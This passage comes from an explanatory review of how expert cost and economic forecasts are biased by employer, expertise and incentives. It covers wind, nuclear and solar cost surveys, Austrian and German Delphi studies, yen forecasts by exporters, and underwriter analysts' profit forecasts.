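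The next table compares these costs with the surveys in 2025 dollars, using a rise of about 36% in American consumer prices since 2014. The 2020 survey's figures are approximate because they rely on a 2019 baseline, about $63 onshore and $122 offshore, calculated backward from its 2050 forecasts. Its figures for 2025 assume a steady rate of decline from that baseline to the 2035 forecast.

| LCOE per MWh, in 2025 dollars | Onshore | Fixed-bottom or all offshore |
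|---|---|---|
| 2015 survey, all respondents, for 2030 | $82 | $161 |
| 2015 survey, leading experts, for 2050 | $56 | $113 |
| 2020 survey, all respondents, for 2025 | $56 | $104 |
| 2020 survey, all respondents, for 2035 | $46 | $80 |
| Actual global average, 2025 | $33 | $78 |
| Actual average in China, 2025 | $27 | $49 |

Global average costs in 2025 were well below what the 2020 respondents had expected by then. The onshore average was already well below their forecast for 2035, and the offshore average was about level with it. IRENA estimates the cost of finance with its own model, so the $2 difference between the offshore average and the 2035 forecast means little. Both averages were well below what the leading experts of 2015 had forecast for 2050.

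However, the global average is not a fair test for all respondents, because Wiser and colleagues asked people about the region they knew best, and in 2020 most answered for Europe or North America. China built about three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025, at much lower cost than other countries. Dardour and colleagues put the onshore average outside China at $51, only modestly below the $56 path from the 2020 survey.

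For offshore wind, the more cautious forecasts look more accurate when China is excluded. New offshore wind in the United States cost $141 per MWh in 2025, above even the approximate 2019 baseline. If China supplied half of the output behind the $78 global average, projects elsewhere averaged about $107, close to the $104 path. If it supplied two-thirds, they averaged about $136, and the median respondent was much too optimistic about the rest of the world. The 2020 survey's high-cost scenario did include near-term cost increases.

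Changes in the cost of finance also lowered wind costs before 2020 and have raised them since. The fall made the optimists of 2015 look better informed about wind technology than they were, and the rise has done the same for the cautious respondents. Scoring respondents on what they knew about wind would require removing the effect of finance from both periods.

Capital cost is a more direct check on the leading experts' reasoning. The global average for offshore projects in 2025 was $2,931 per kW, or about $2,150 in 2014 dollars, which is 53% below the 2015 survey's default of $4,600. The leading experts had expected an 18% fall by 2030 and the others 14%, so the leading experts were only slightly closer. They also expected the capacity factor to rise by 11% from a default of 45%, but the global average in 2025 was 41%. China's large share affects these averages too, so they are weak evidence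 of how well respondents understood their own regions.

The same researchers have not produced a comparable new round of cost forecasts. Several of them later worked on a survey of 71 experts, which Beiter describes in *Wind Energy Economics*, but it covered where onshore wind farms will stand and what turbines they will use. The experts expect tighter limits on sites by 2040, along with fewer and larger turbines.

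## Solar and nuclear cost surveys: industry, academic and government experts

The wind surveys included too few equipment manufacturers to show whether they differ from the rest of the industry. Three related studies got larger groups by pooling individual answers from several surveys on nuclear power, solar power and other energy technologies. They estimated how forecasts vary with a respondent's employer and region, and with how the survey was run.

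### Nuclear power: industry expected the highest costs

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys with 67 respondents in total. Harvard University surveyed 25 experts in the United States online, and Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute, surveyed 30 in Europe in much the same way. At Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), 12 experts filled in a paper questionnaire at a meeting.

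All three teams had asked for the "overnight" capital cost of a reactor in 2030, which is what it would cost to build if construction took no time and so incurred no interest. Anadón and colleagues could therefore put the answers on a common scale, 2010 dollars per kW. The Harvard and FEEM respondents gave estimates for several reactor designs and up to four levels of public research funding, so 67 people supplied 393 best guesses.

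Comparing the groups' plain averages could mislead. If industry experts answered more often about expensive designs, they would look pessimistic even if they agreed with academics about every design. A regression reduces this problem by estimating the effects of several traits at once:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(research budget) + c₁ × industry + c₂ × public institution + c₃ × US + c₄ × advanced design + c₅ × small reactor + error

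The industry term is 1 for a respondent who works in industry and 0 for anyone else, and the other traits are coded the same way. The coefficient c₁ is the average gap between industry and academic answers that match on region, design and research budget. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient c multiplies the cost by e^c.

| Trait | Coefficient | Effect on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
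| Industry, compared with academia | 0.312 | +37% |
| Public institution, compared with academia | 0.141 | +15% |
| United States, compared with Europe | −0.220 | −20% |
| Advanced large design, compared with current large design | 0.228 | +26% |
| Small reactor, compared with current large design | 0.240 | +27% |
| Doubling of the research budget | −0.084 × ln 2 | −6% |

Anadón and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, so they report 31–32% for industry and 8% for a doubling of the research budget.

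Suppose an academic expects a reactor to cost $4,872 per kW, the average of all 393 best guesses. The corresponding industry forecast is 4,872 × e^0.312 = 4,872 × 1.366 = $6,656 per kW. For a 1,000 MW reactor, the difference is nearly $1.8 billion. According to the same equation, a government would have to cut its research budget to about a fortieth of its current size to raise the expected cost by that much.

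The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat the 393 answers as independent. Each person gave about six answers, and someone who is pessimistic about one design is usually pessimistic about the others. Differences between respondents account for about half of the variation that the traits leave unexplained, which would make the true margins roughly twice as wide. The gap between public institutions and academia would then range from about zero to 33%, so it could be due to chance. If the industry estimate is about equally precise, industry's gap would range from 18% to 58%, still clearly above zero.

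Anadón and colleagues suggest that company staff think more about wages, materials and licensing than academics do, and that Europeans had recently seen reactor projects run over budget. However, respondents forecast costs for their own region, so the regional gap may partly reflect real differences in reactor costs. Only ten answers came from the CMU meeting, and they were 7% lower than the online answers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

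### Solar power: no clear gap between employers

*The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, 2015) pooled five surveys on solar panels, with 65 experts, from 2007 to 2011. These answers were much harder to compare. FEEM asked for the LCOE, Harvard for ten separate quantities such as the price, efficiency and life of a panel, and CMU for panel costs and efficiency. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) asked how likely panels were to meet certain targets by 2050.

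Verdolini and colleagues converted every answer to a levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) for 2030, using the same assumptions about sunshine and a 10% cost of finance. They grouped research budgets into low, medium and high because 40% of the answers had no dollar amount. Their main analysis uses 178 answers from 39 people. Its equation resembles the nuclear one but adds a term for each respondent, to account for people who tend to answer high or low. The margins of error also account for correlation between answers from the same person.

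The table shows the estimated differences in the best guess. The 95% interval, calculated here from the published coefficients and p-values, is the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Difference in expected cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, compared with industry | −4% | −28% to +29% |
| Public institutions, compared with industry | +26% | −7% to +72% |
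| Europe, compared with the United States | +17% | −37% to +117% |
| In person, compared with online | −49% | −68% to −17% |

The intervals don't fully support Verdolini and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of experts had no effect on the best guesses. Academics' nuclear forecasts were 27% below industry's, and a gap of that size just fits within the solar interval for academics. The evidence that solar differs from nuclear is stronger for public institutions, whose nuclear forecasts were 16% below industry's, a gap that falls outside their solar interval.

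*The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, an earlier draft of the solar study by Anadon, Liu and colleagues, shows how much such results can depend on the choice of model. It reported that private-sector experts were more optimistic than the rest. Public-sector experts' estimates of the low (10th-percentile) cost were about double those of industry experts. When the researchers dropped the third of the answers that had no dollar research budget, the public-sector estimates were a third lower than industry's.

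The draft's equation gave every respondent a separate constant. Because each respondent's employer stayed the same throughout the survey, the equation could not separate the effect of the employer from the effect of the person. When Anadón and colleagues added separate constants for respondents in the nuclear study, the industry coefficient rose from 0.312 to 0.906, and they sensibly based their interpretation on the simpler equation.

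### More people, but the same panels

Pooling surveys helps mainly by making each group of experts larger. Industry experts supplied 27% of the nuclear answers, which would mean about 18 people if every expert gave the same number of answers. If a single survey had six industry experts, tripling that to 18 would narrow the margin of error by about 40%. Pooling also lets researchers compare survey methods.

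Pooling surveys cannot turn hand-picked panels into a random sample. If every team tends to invite academics who work on new reactor designs and believe in them, a pooled study will include more of these academics and estimate their views more precisely, rather than those of academics in general.

Pooling the surveys also makes it hard to separate the effects of traits that occur together. All the European solar experts came from FEEM's survey. The main solar analysis left out a survey by the research group Near Zero because that survey specified how much solar capacity the world would build instead of a research budget. That left Harvard's as the only online survey, so the large "in person" effect is a difference between Harvard's survey and three others. Harvard's long list of separate questions might explain that difference just as well as the lack of an interviewer.

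This also affects the comparison of employers. According to a tally in the earlier draft, Harvard's 11 solar respondents included six from industry and one academic, while CMU's 18 included four from industry and nine academics. Harvard's answers were much higher. The regression attributes most of that difference to the survey and little to the employers, but with so few surveys, that split could easily be wrong. Verdolini and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign similar experts to different kinds of survey.

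### Five technologies, and the width of experts' ranges

Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, extended the method to 16 surveys and 169 experts. They covered nuclear power, solar power, electricity from biomass, biofuels, and the capture of carbon dioxide from power stations. They converted the answers to 2010 dollars per kWh, but which costs they counted depended on the technology. For nuclear power they included only construction, for example. They therefore pooled all five technologies only for a relative measure of uncertainty:

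range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ 50th percentile

A respondent who answers $4,000, $5,000 and $7,000 has a range of 0.6. The regression replaces the logarithm of cost with the logarithm of this range and includes terms for employer, region, survey mode, technology and research budget.

Experts' ranges were 33% wider in surveys conducted in person (95% interval 15% to 54%). Academics' ranges were 12% wider than those of industry experts (1% to 23%), and Europeans' were 12% narrower than Americans' (5% to 19%). Ranges from experts at public institutions were 6% wider than those from industry, but this difference could be due to chance.

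Wider ranges are probably an improvement, since actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*). Interviews widened the ranges mostly by lowering the low estimate. Nemet and colleagues think a good interviewer prompts people to consider more technical possibilities, but they acknowledge that people who agree to a long interview may simply be more open-minded.

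The result for academics comes mostly from nuclear power, where their ranges were 21% wider than industry's, while on solar power there was almost no difference. The nuclear result may not mean that academics felt less sure, because their best guesses were also about 27% lower than industry's. Dividing the same range in dollars by a best guess that much smaller would make the range look 37% wider.

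Nemet and colleagues also compared low (10th-percentile) cost estimates separately for each technology. A higher 10th-percentile estimate means a more cautious view of how low costs could be.

| Technology | Experts | Industry compared with academia | Industry compared with public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 66 | More cautious | More cautious |
| Solar power | 39 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
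| Electricity from biomass | 23 | No clear difference | More cautious |
| Biofuels | 24 | More optimistic | More optimistic |
| Carbon capture | 8 | More cautious (weak evidence) | No clear difference |

Industry experts are still more cautious about nuclear power in this analysis, where the margins of error allow for repeated answers from the same person. But they are not more cautious about every technology, and they are less cautious about biofuels. An organiser therefore cannot correct a panel of academics by adding a fixed percentage to their forecasts.

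### Which group came closer to actual costs

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Simple models, based on learning curves or time trends, gave medians closer to the actual costs than the experts' medians, and the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

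The solar experts were far too pessimistic. Their best guesses for 2030 averaged 16 cents per kWh in 2010 dollars and ranged from 4 to 54 cents. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* extended the 1977–2009 price trend and projected 6 cents for household systems in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030.

IRENA put the average cost of building a large solar plant in 2024 at $691 per kW, or about $480 in 2010 dollars. The surveys' LCOE figures assume a 10% cost of finance and output at 12% of the maximum. Under those assumptions, a plant that lasts 25 years produces electricity for about 5 cents per kWh before operating costs. The experts' average also includes household systems, which cost more, but their forecasts for large plants alone would still average roughly 13 cents.

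The differences between types of employer are small compared with an error of that size. The largest estimated gap, with public institutions about 32% above academia, amounts to about 5 cents on a 16-cent forecast. A few individuals came close to the actual cost, but a survey of only industry, only academics or only public institutions would still have produced a forecast far above it. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many solar projections are still too pessimistic.

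Industry experts' forecasts of nuclear costs look closest so far. The average forecast and the estimated gaps between groups imply about $4,200 per kW for academics, $4,800 for public institutions and $5,700 for industry. The two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or nearly $16,000 per kW including interest. Even if interest and inflation since 2010 made up half of that, the rest would be well above the industry figure. The American experts, who expected lower costs than the Europeans, also look too optimistic. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one site with the first American reactors of their design, and the forecasts were for 2030.

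Surveys may produce better cost forecasts when they ask experts about the technology instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project must customise them. Researchers then estimate the technology's future cost from the record of technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

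## German and Austrian technology foresight: self-rated top experts

In two large surveys about future technology, published in Germany in 1993 and in Austria in 1998, respondents graded their own knowledge of each topic, whereas in the wind surveys the organisers decided who counted as a leading expert. The economist Gunther Tichy later compared the answers of people who gave themselves the top grade with the answers of the rest. The self-rated top experts were more optimistic on almost every question, and those who worked in business were usually the most optimistic. In 2015, by contrast, wind turbine manufacturers were unusually cautious about offshore costs.

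### How a Delphi survey works

Both surveys used the Delphi method, which Aichholzer (2002) describes in *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* as an anonymous survey in two or more rounds. After the first round, the organisers send respondents the same questions again, along with the average answer to each and how widely the answers varied. Respondents can then keep or change their answers. Since nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous professor has no more influence than anyone else. In the evaluations that Aichholzer reviews, Delphi panels forecast more accurately than ordinary discussion groups but did not consistently outperform groups using other structured methods. The answers nearly always move closer together between rounds. Some respondents may be learning from the feedback, while others may just be conforming.

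Austria's science ministry wanted to know which innovations the country could become a leader in within 15 years. The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna first brought together 128 experts in seven fields, including new materials, transport, lifelong learning and medical technology. They wrote 271 statements about the future. One was that developers would produce biosensors that could detect specific allergens in air or water to warn people with asthma. ITA then sent the statements to a much larger group, aiming for an even balance of researchers, business people, and staff of public bodies and associations. In the first round, 1,638 people replied (46% of those invited), and 1,127 replied in the second.

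For each statement, respondents first graded their own knowledge from 1 (best) to 5, as in Austrian schools. ITA ignored answers from people who gave themselves a 4 or 5. Tichy called those who chose 1 "top experts" and compared them with those who chose 2 or 3. The same engineer could therefore be a top expert on quiet trains and an ordinary expert on electric buses.

The German survey closely followed a Japanese questionnaire, according to *Technik-Visionen nach der Jahrtausendwende* (1995), a conference paper on the results. The survey covered 16 fields and, unlike the Austrian one, included innovations that might be decades away.

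### Where the top experts were more optimistic

Tichy (2002) found in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. A summary of the Austrian results by ITA (2002) ranks the gaps between top experts and the others by size but gives no figures. The table combines that ranking with Aichholzer's description of the questionnaire.

| Question about each innovation | Form of answer | Gap between top experts and others |
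|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to become reality in Austria within 15 years? | Grade from 1 to 5 | Especially large |
| How innovative is it? | Grade from 1 to 5 | Especially large |
| How important is it? | Grade from 1 to 5 | Especially large |
| Could Austria lead in research and development? | Yes or no | Smaller |
| Could Austria lead in commercial use? | Yes or no | Smaller |
| Could Austria lead in putting it into practice in organisations and society? | Yes or no | Smallest |

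Only the first question and the three about leadership require forecasts. No later event can show that an expert was wrong to call an innovation important, so the gap on importance may reflect enthusiasm rather than mistaken forecasts.

The gap was widest in transport and lifelong learning and narrowest in new materials and environmentally friendly production. It was also wider for innovations that were less demanding and closer to realisation, and considerably wider for organisational innovations than for purely technical ones. ÖAW's *Technologie*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' page on the project, reports that respondents as a whole rather doubted that organisational innovations could succeed, so the top experts may have been less doubtful about them rather than optimistic.

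Top experts in business were more optimistic than other business experts in all seven fields and on every question. They were also more optimistic than top experts in universities and public administration in every field except medicine, where the university scientists were the most optimistic. Tichy adds that top business experts were especially optimistic about realisation, innovativeness and leadership in commercial use.

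Top experts were more optimistic than their colleagues in 18 of the 21 combinations of seven fields and three types of employer. The exceptions were academics in transport, and both academics and officials in environmentally friendly production. If each combination had an even chance of going either way, top experts would be more optimistic in 18 or more of them in less than one in a thousand surveys. Chance is therefore a much less plausible explanation here than for the gap between 12 wind manufacturers and 16 developers.

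### Tichy's insider explanation

Tichy attributes the gap mainly to the top experts' position as insiders, and ITA's summary gives three reasons. People who work intensively on a subject find it fascinating and so think it more promising than subjects they don't work on. They also underestimate difficulties they believe they can influence. Finally, they simplify the world by concentrating on their own part of it, and so overlook what others must do before an innovation can succeed.

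Suppose a chemist has spent ten years on antibodies that react to pollen. The chemist knows that the reaction works and has plans for the remaining laboratory problems. But an asthma warning system also needs a manufacturer, regulatory approval, someone to pay for the sensors, and patients who will act on the warnings. Tichy calls these the problems of realisation and diffusion, and the chemist has no special knowledge of them.

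The large gap on organisational innovations fits this explanation well, because no one can reorganise a school system or a transport network alone. The results for business fit it less well. Company staff deal with customers, suppliers and regulators more than academics do, so if top experts erred mainly by forgetting about these groups, academics should be more optimistic than company staff. Involvement would have to outweigh that practical knowledge. ITA itself calls the strength of industry's optimism surprising.

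The gap could also be a selection effect, because few researchers would spend years on a sensor they expected to fail. ITA's list may have added to this, because the 128 experts who wrote its statements were looking for the innovations with the best prospects. If they or their close colleagues then gave themselves a 1 on the same statements, some of the extra optimism existed before anyone answered the survey.

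Desirability bias is harder to assess. The Austrian questionnaire had a yes-or-no question about whether each innovation was desirable, and 92% of respondents said yes. With so little variation, the answers cannot show whether the top experts wanted the innovations more strongly than the others did.

### Lobbying and generous grading

Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate. ITA's invitation stressed that the minister intended to act on the results, and Aichholzer lists the chance of influence among the main reasons experts take part in such surveys. According to ÖAW, the results did directly affect new support programmes for environmentally friendly production, and most of the proposals selected under a later scheme for research centres were in fields the survey had identified as promising. Anonymity protected individuals from embarrassment, but a high score could still benefit a respondent's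 whole field.

Lobbying probably does not explain most of the gap in optimism between top experts and their colleagues. The ministry wanted to find fields in which Austria could lead, so lobbying should have made the gap widest on the questions about Austrian leadership, but it was narrower there. Top experts in environmentally friendly production, which gained new support, were also among the least inclined to be more optimistic than their colleagues. Lobbying fits the business respondents better, because they were especially optimistic about commercial leadership, from which their own companies might profit.

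Another possible explanation is that some respondents grade more generously than others. Respondents used the same five-point scale to grade their own knowledge and to grade an innovation's likelihood, novelty and importance. Someone who gave out 1s, the best grade, freely would look both more expert and more optimistic than a stricter colleague with the same beliefs. The three questions with the largest gaps were the three that used this scale.

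This cannot be the whole explanation, because ITA found the same kind of gap in the German survey, where respondents estimated when an innovation would arrive. But it could have widened the Austrian gap considerably. One could test this by comparing each person's answers on statements where they gave themselves a 1 with their answers where they gave themselves a 2 or 3. Someone who grades generously would do so in both cases, so any remaining difference would have to come from something else, such as knowledge of the topic or attachment to it.

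### What happened to the German forecasts

The Austrian forecasts ran to about 2012, so in 2002 Tichy could not yet compare them with outcomes. He instead inferred a bias from the gap between the top experts' forecasts and those of the others. In the German survey, the top experts had also been much more optimistic than the others, especially about innovations expected in the short and medium term. That survey was nearly a decade old by 2002, so ITA asked specialists which of the innovations with a ten-year horizon had arrived.

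The top experts' optimism proved right in a fifth of cases and wrong in a third. In the rest, almost half, it was unclear whether the innovation had arrived. The top experts were right in three out of eight of the clear cases. If every unclear case had eventually counted in their favour, they would have been right two-thirds of the time overall. ITA concludes that the optimism came mostly from the top experts' insider role and only to a small extent from better judgement.

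This is evidence of optimism bias, but weaker evidence that the less specialised experts forecast better. Suppose the top experts expected an innovation in 2000, the others expected it in 2010, and it arrived in 2003. A check in 2002 would count the top experts as wrong, although they missed by three years and the others by seven. Ranking the two groups requires knowing how large each group's errors were, including on innovations that arrived late.

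The choice of innovations may also have made the record look worse. If ITA chose those that respondents had expected within ten years, it would have included many that they expected too early and left out any that they expected much later but that arrived quickly. This selection makes almost any group of forecasters look too optimistic. On the other hand, the specialists who judged the outcomes may have been too ready to count innovations in their own field as having arrived, which would have made the top experts look better.

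ITA's result also covers the top experts as one group, so it doesn't show whether the extra optimism of those in business was mistaken. They may have known about products their companies were about to launch.

The Austrian organisers wanted the survey to influence the future as well as predict it. Aichholzer calls this a "decision Delphi", in which the people whose decisions will shape a technology learn what the others expect and can coordinate their plans. A company that sees strong confidence in biosensors may invest in them, which helps make the forecast come true. If that happens often, a later check would credit the optimists with foresight for outcomes that their optimism had partly caused.

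### Whether a panel should be mixed

Tichy concludes that self-rating is a suitable way to select experts, but that organisers should not rely only on those who give themselves the top grade. He recommends mixing people with different employers and different degrees and kinds of knowledge. ITA argues that less specialised experts often have a more open and realistic view of a field's prospects. A panel with enough of each kind has to be fairly large, which is one reason Tichy prefers Delphi surveys to small panels of specialists.

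Mixing top experts with other respondents reduces a group's bias without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the proportions. Suppose top experts expect an innovation in six years and the others expect it in ten. A panel with one top expert in five gives an average of 9.2 years, and a panel with equal numbers gives eight. The most accurate panel would have no top experts if the innovation takes 12 years, and only top experts if it takes six. A mixed panel protects the organisers from the worse of the two errors when they don't know which group to trust, but it may not be the most accurate panel on any particular question.

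The case for mixing leading experts with less eminent respondents is weaker where progress tends to exceed expectations. In the 2015 wind survey, adding the less eminent group made the offshore forecast less accurate.

Organisers can also widen a panel too far. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate. Prompts to reason in a structured way helped them, but they remained well behind the economists. Tichy's proposal is more moderate, because his less specialised experts rated their own knowledge of the topic as at least middling, while the households were a sample of the general public. But the result suggests that distance from a subject is not an advantage in itself.

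If specialists go wrong mainly because they overlook markets, politics and users, organisers could brief them on these factors instead of recruiting other people. In a pilot test, forecasters given briefings on the policy, economic and social factors that affect a technology gave wider ranges than those given no help. Wider ranges would address overconfidence but might not correct a best guess that is too early.

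A panel's mix of expertise may change between rounds. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined a later German survey, Delphi '98, which had more than 1,000 statements about the future. In most of its 12 fields, people with less expertise were more likely to drop out before the second round. If top experts made up 20% of a panel, and 85% of them returned but only 65% of the others did, their share would rise to about 25%.

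In the same study, respondents with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average answer. Suppose three top experts expect an innovation in 2005 and seven other respondents expect it in 2011, for an average of 2009.2. If only the other seven move, each going halfway to that average, the second-round average is 2008.6. The forecast is now more than seven months earlier and the panel appears to agree more, although the respondents have learned only what the others think.

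## Currency, growth and profit forecasts by people with money at stake

ITA waited nearly a decade to check the German technology forecasts, and almost half of the results were still unclear. Forecasts of exchange rates, economic growth and company profits are easier to check, because the outcomes are known within months or a few years and forecasters make new forecasts regularly. Many of these forecasters also have a commercial stake, because their employer may gain from a particular outcome or from a forecast that clients like.

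### Exporters and importers on the yen

A Japanese carmaker that sells in the United States earns dollars and pays most of its costs in yen, so a weaker yen raises its profits. A Japanese importer benefits from a stronger yen. Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, compared such firms' forecasts using 51 telephone surveys by the Japan Center for International Finance from May 1985 to June 1987. Twice a month, the centre asked currency specialists at 44 firms to forecast the yen–dollar rate one, three and six months ahead. The firms were 15 banks and brokers, nine exporters, six trading companies, five importers, five life insurers and four securities companies. Every firm answered every survey, so missing replies could not distort the comparison.

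The analysis treats each forecast as the sum of three parts:

forecast = shared view of public news + the firm's own lean + random noise

Subtracting the panel's average from a firm's forecast removes the view the firms share. Averaging the differences over 51 surveys removes most of the noise and leaves the firm's consistent lean. The table gives each group's lean in percent, with a plus sign if the group expected a weaker yen than the panel did.

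| Group | One month ahead | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | +0.65 | +1.29 | +1.83 |
| Securities companies | +0.31 | +0.56 | +0.74 |
| Banks and brokers | +0.02 | −0.23 | −0.94 |
| Life insurers | −0.33 | −0.82 | +0.30 |
| Importers | −0.52 | −0.08 | −0.43 |
| Trading companies | −0.54 | −1.02 | −0.91 |

Exporters expected a weaker yen than others did, and importers expected a stronger one. Ito calls this pattern "wishful expectations" in the published version of the paper (Ito 1990). The evidence is much stronger for exporters, whose tendency was statistically clear at all three horizons, than for importers, whose tendency was clear only at one month. Trading companies consistently leaned towards a stronger yen, and Ito counts them with the importers because they handled more imports than exports. But imports brought in only slightly more of the leading trading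 companies' revenue than exports did in 1983 (24% against 20%), so these companies had much less to gain from a strong yen than a pure importer did.

These leans were small compared with the error all the groups shared. Suppose a dollar costs 200 yen on the day of a survey. Going by their average expectations over the two years, exporters would forecast about 204 yen in six months' time, trading companies 198 and the whole panel 200. The average actual change over six months would take the rate to about 176. Exporters and trading companies would be less than 6 yen apart, while the trading companies, the more accurate of the two, would miss by 22 yen. Removing the nine exporters would move the panel's average by about 1 yen.

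Exporters' forecasts were further off than the others' because the yen rose. As with the leading wind experts, a record from one such period is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### Why exporters leaned towards a weak yen

The centre published the panel's average the day after each survey. Exporters might therefore have exaggerated on purpose, hoping that traders would see the average, sell yen and push the rate down. Ito doubts that this strategy explains the lean. To move the average by 1%, a single firm would have had to misstate its own forecast by 44%, which the centre would have noticed. The firms could not easily have colluded either, because the centre kept the list of respondents secret. And if traders had known that exporters had a reason to lie, they would have ignored the survey.

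Ito also suggests that a currency specialist who saw the company's internal exchange rate every day might have drifted towards it in their forecasts, without wishful thinking or deceit. Japanese manufacturers and trading companies set such a rate for their own accounts, perhaps a slightly favourable one to encourage the sales department.

Forecasts can also be biased because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes this as a simpler explanation than strategic behaviour, but it does not fit the exporters. A company that plans for a weak yen and gets a strong one may make a loss, so caution should have pushed exporters towards forecasting a strong yen, but their forecasts were biased towards a weak one.

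That leaves honest wishful thinking as the most likely explanation, but only by elimination, since the survey can't show whether the firms believed their forecasts. Ito also tested each group's forecasts for bias, and at six months only banks and importers passed. *Rationality and Heterogeneity of Survey Forecasts of the Yen-Dollar Exchange Rate*, which updates and extends the study, warns that the usual test has low power, meaning that it often misses real bias. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that banks and importers were neutral.

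### Growth forecasts designed to win attention

Some forecasters have no stake in the outcome but gain if they become known for predicting it. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, present a model in which economists who all know the true probability of each outcome still publish different forecasts. In the model, clients who use forecasts intensively monitor each economist's record closely and reward accuracy. Occasional clients go to whoever did best last time, so economists also gain from being more accurate than everyone else.

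Suppose 20 economists forecast next year's growth and care only about winning a prize, which is shared by those who get it exactly right. The most likely outcome is 3%, with a probability of 40%. If all 20 forecast 3%, each can expect 2% of the prize on average (40% divided by 20). An economist who switches to 5%, which has a probability of only 10%, would not have to share the prize and can expect 10% of it on average. Others have the same reason to switch, and they stop only when every forecast pays equally well on average.

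| Growth | True probability | Economists who forecast it | Expected share of the prize for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 5% |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| 3% | 40% | 8 | 5% |
| 4% | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5% |

The forecasts now have the same distribution as the possible outcomes. A reader would think the panel was divided, although all 20 economists hold the same belief and are equally unsure. The competition also makes individual forecasts less accurate. If everyone forecast 3%, the average error would be 0.8 percentage points, but with the forecasts in the table it is 1.2 points. The panel's median is still 3%, because the economists who aim too high balance those who aim too low.

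Accuracy matters too, and it matters more to some employers than to others. Banks and industrial companies use their economists' forecasts to make decisions, while independent forecasters have to attract customers and gain more from publicity. Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of forecasts of American growth from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a regular survey of professional forecasters. They sorted the forecasters into six groups by type of employer. As the model predicts, economists at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the average forecast, and independent forecasters strayed furthest from it.

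In an earlier version of the paper, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997) report that the average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it substantially. This alone does not show that they did so strategically, because averaging also cancels honest mistakes. The ranking by employer is better evidence, but it could be a selection effect if economists with unusual views tend to leave banks and set up on their own. The survey does not record private beliefs, so Laster and colleagues infer the strategy from how well the forecasts match the incentives. A more direct test would be to ask the same economists for a signed forecast and an anonymous one.

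Research on how forecasters revise their numbers suggests that seeking publicity does not fully explain extreme forecasts. Individual forecasters tend to revise too much in response to news, as an economist who wants to stand out might. But *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds the same pattern among people who do not call themselves professional forecasters and who presumably have less to gain from attention.

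A stake in publicity affects a survey differently from a stake in the exchange rate. Nine exporters who all hope for a weak yen shift the average in one direction, and adding more exporters shifts it further. Independent growth forecasters, who have a stake in publicity, err in both directions, so the median of a large group should be roughly right, although a small group could still be lopsided by chance.

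Political preferences can also bias growth forecasts, even where no money is obviously at stake. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes research by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, who matched forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic survey to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted 0.3–0.4 percentage points more growth, relative to Democratic forecasters. The Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents, which counts against the idea that they understood Republican policies better.

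This looks like desirability bias, but people who sincerely expect faster growth should usually expect lower unemployment too, and the researchers found no such gap in unemployment forecasts. Any gap may have been too small to detect, since by a common rule of thumb an extra 0.35 points of growth lowers unemployment by less than 0.2 points.

### Analysts whose bank serves the company

The conflict of interest is most direct in investment banks. When a company sells new shares, a bank known as the underwriter manages the sale for a large fee. The same bank employs analysts who forecast the company's profits and advise investors whether to buy its shares. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), report that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn two to four times the bonuses of other analysts. They also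 quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo, which a newspaper published in 1992: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied listed American companies that sold new shares between 1989 and 1994. For each company, they paired the last forecast the lead underwriter's analyst made before the sale with one made at about the same time by an analyst whose bank had no such role. Both analysts judged the same company, so the tendency of underwriters to have better clients cannot explain the gap between the two forecasts.

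| What the analysts published | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| This year's profit, as a percentage of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's profit, as a percentage of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Expected profit growth per year over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Advice to buy ("buy" or "strong buy") | 80% | 61% |
| Advice to sell ("sell" or "strong sell") | 0.7% | 5.8% |

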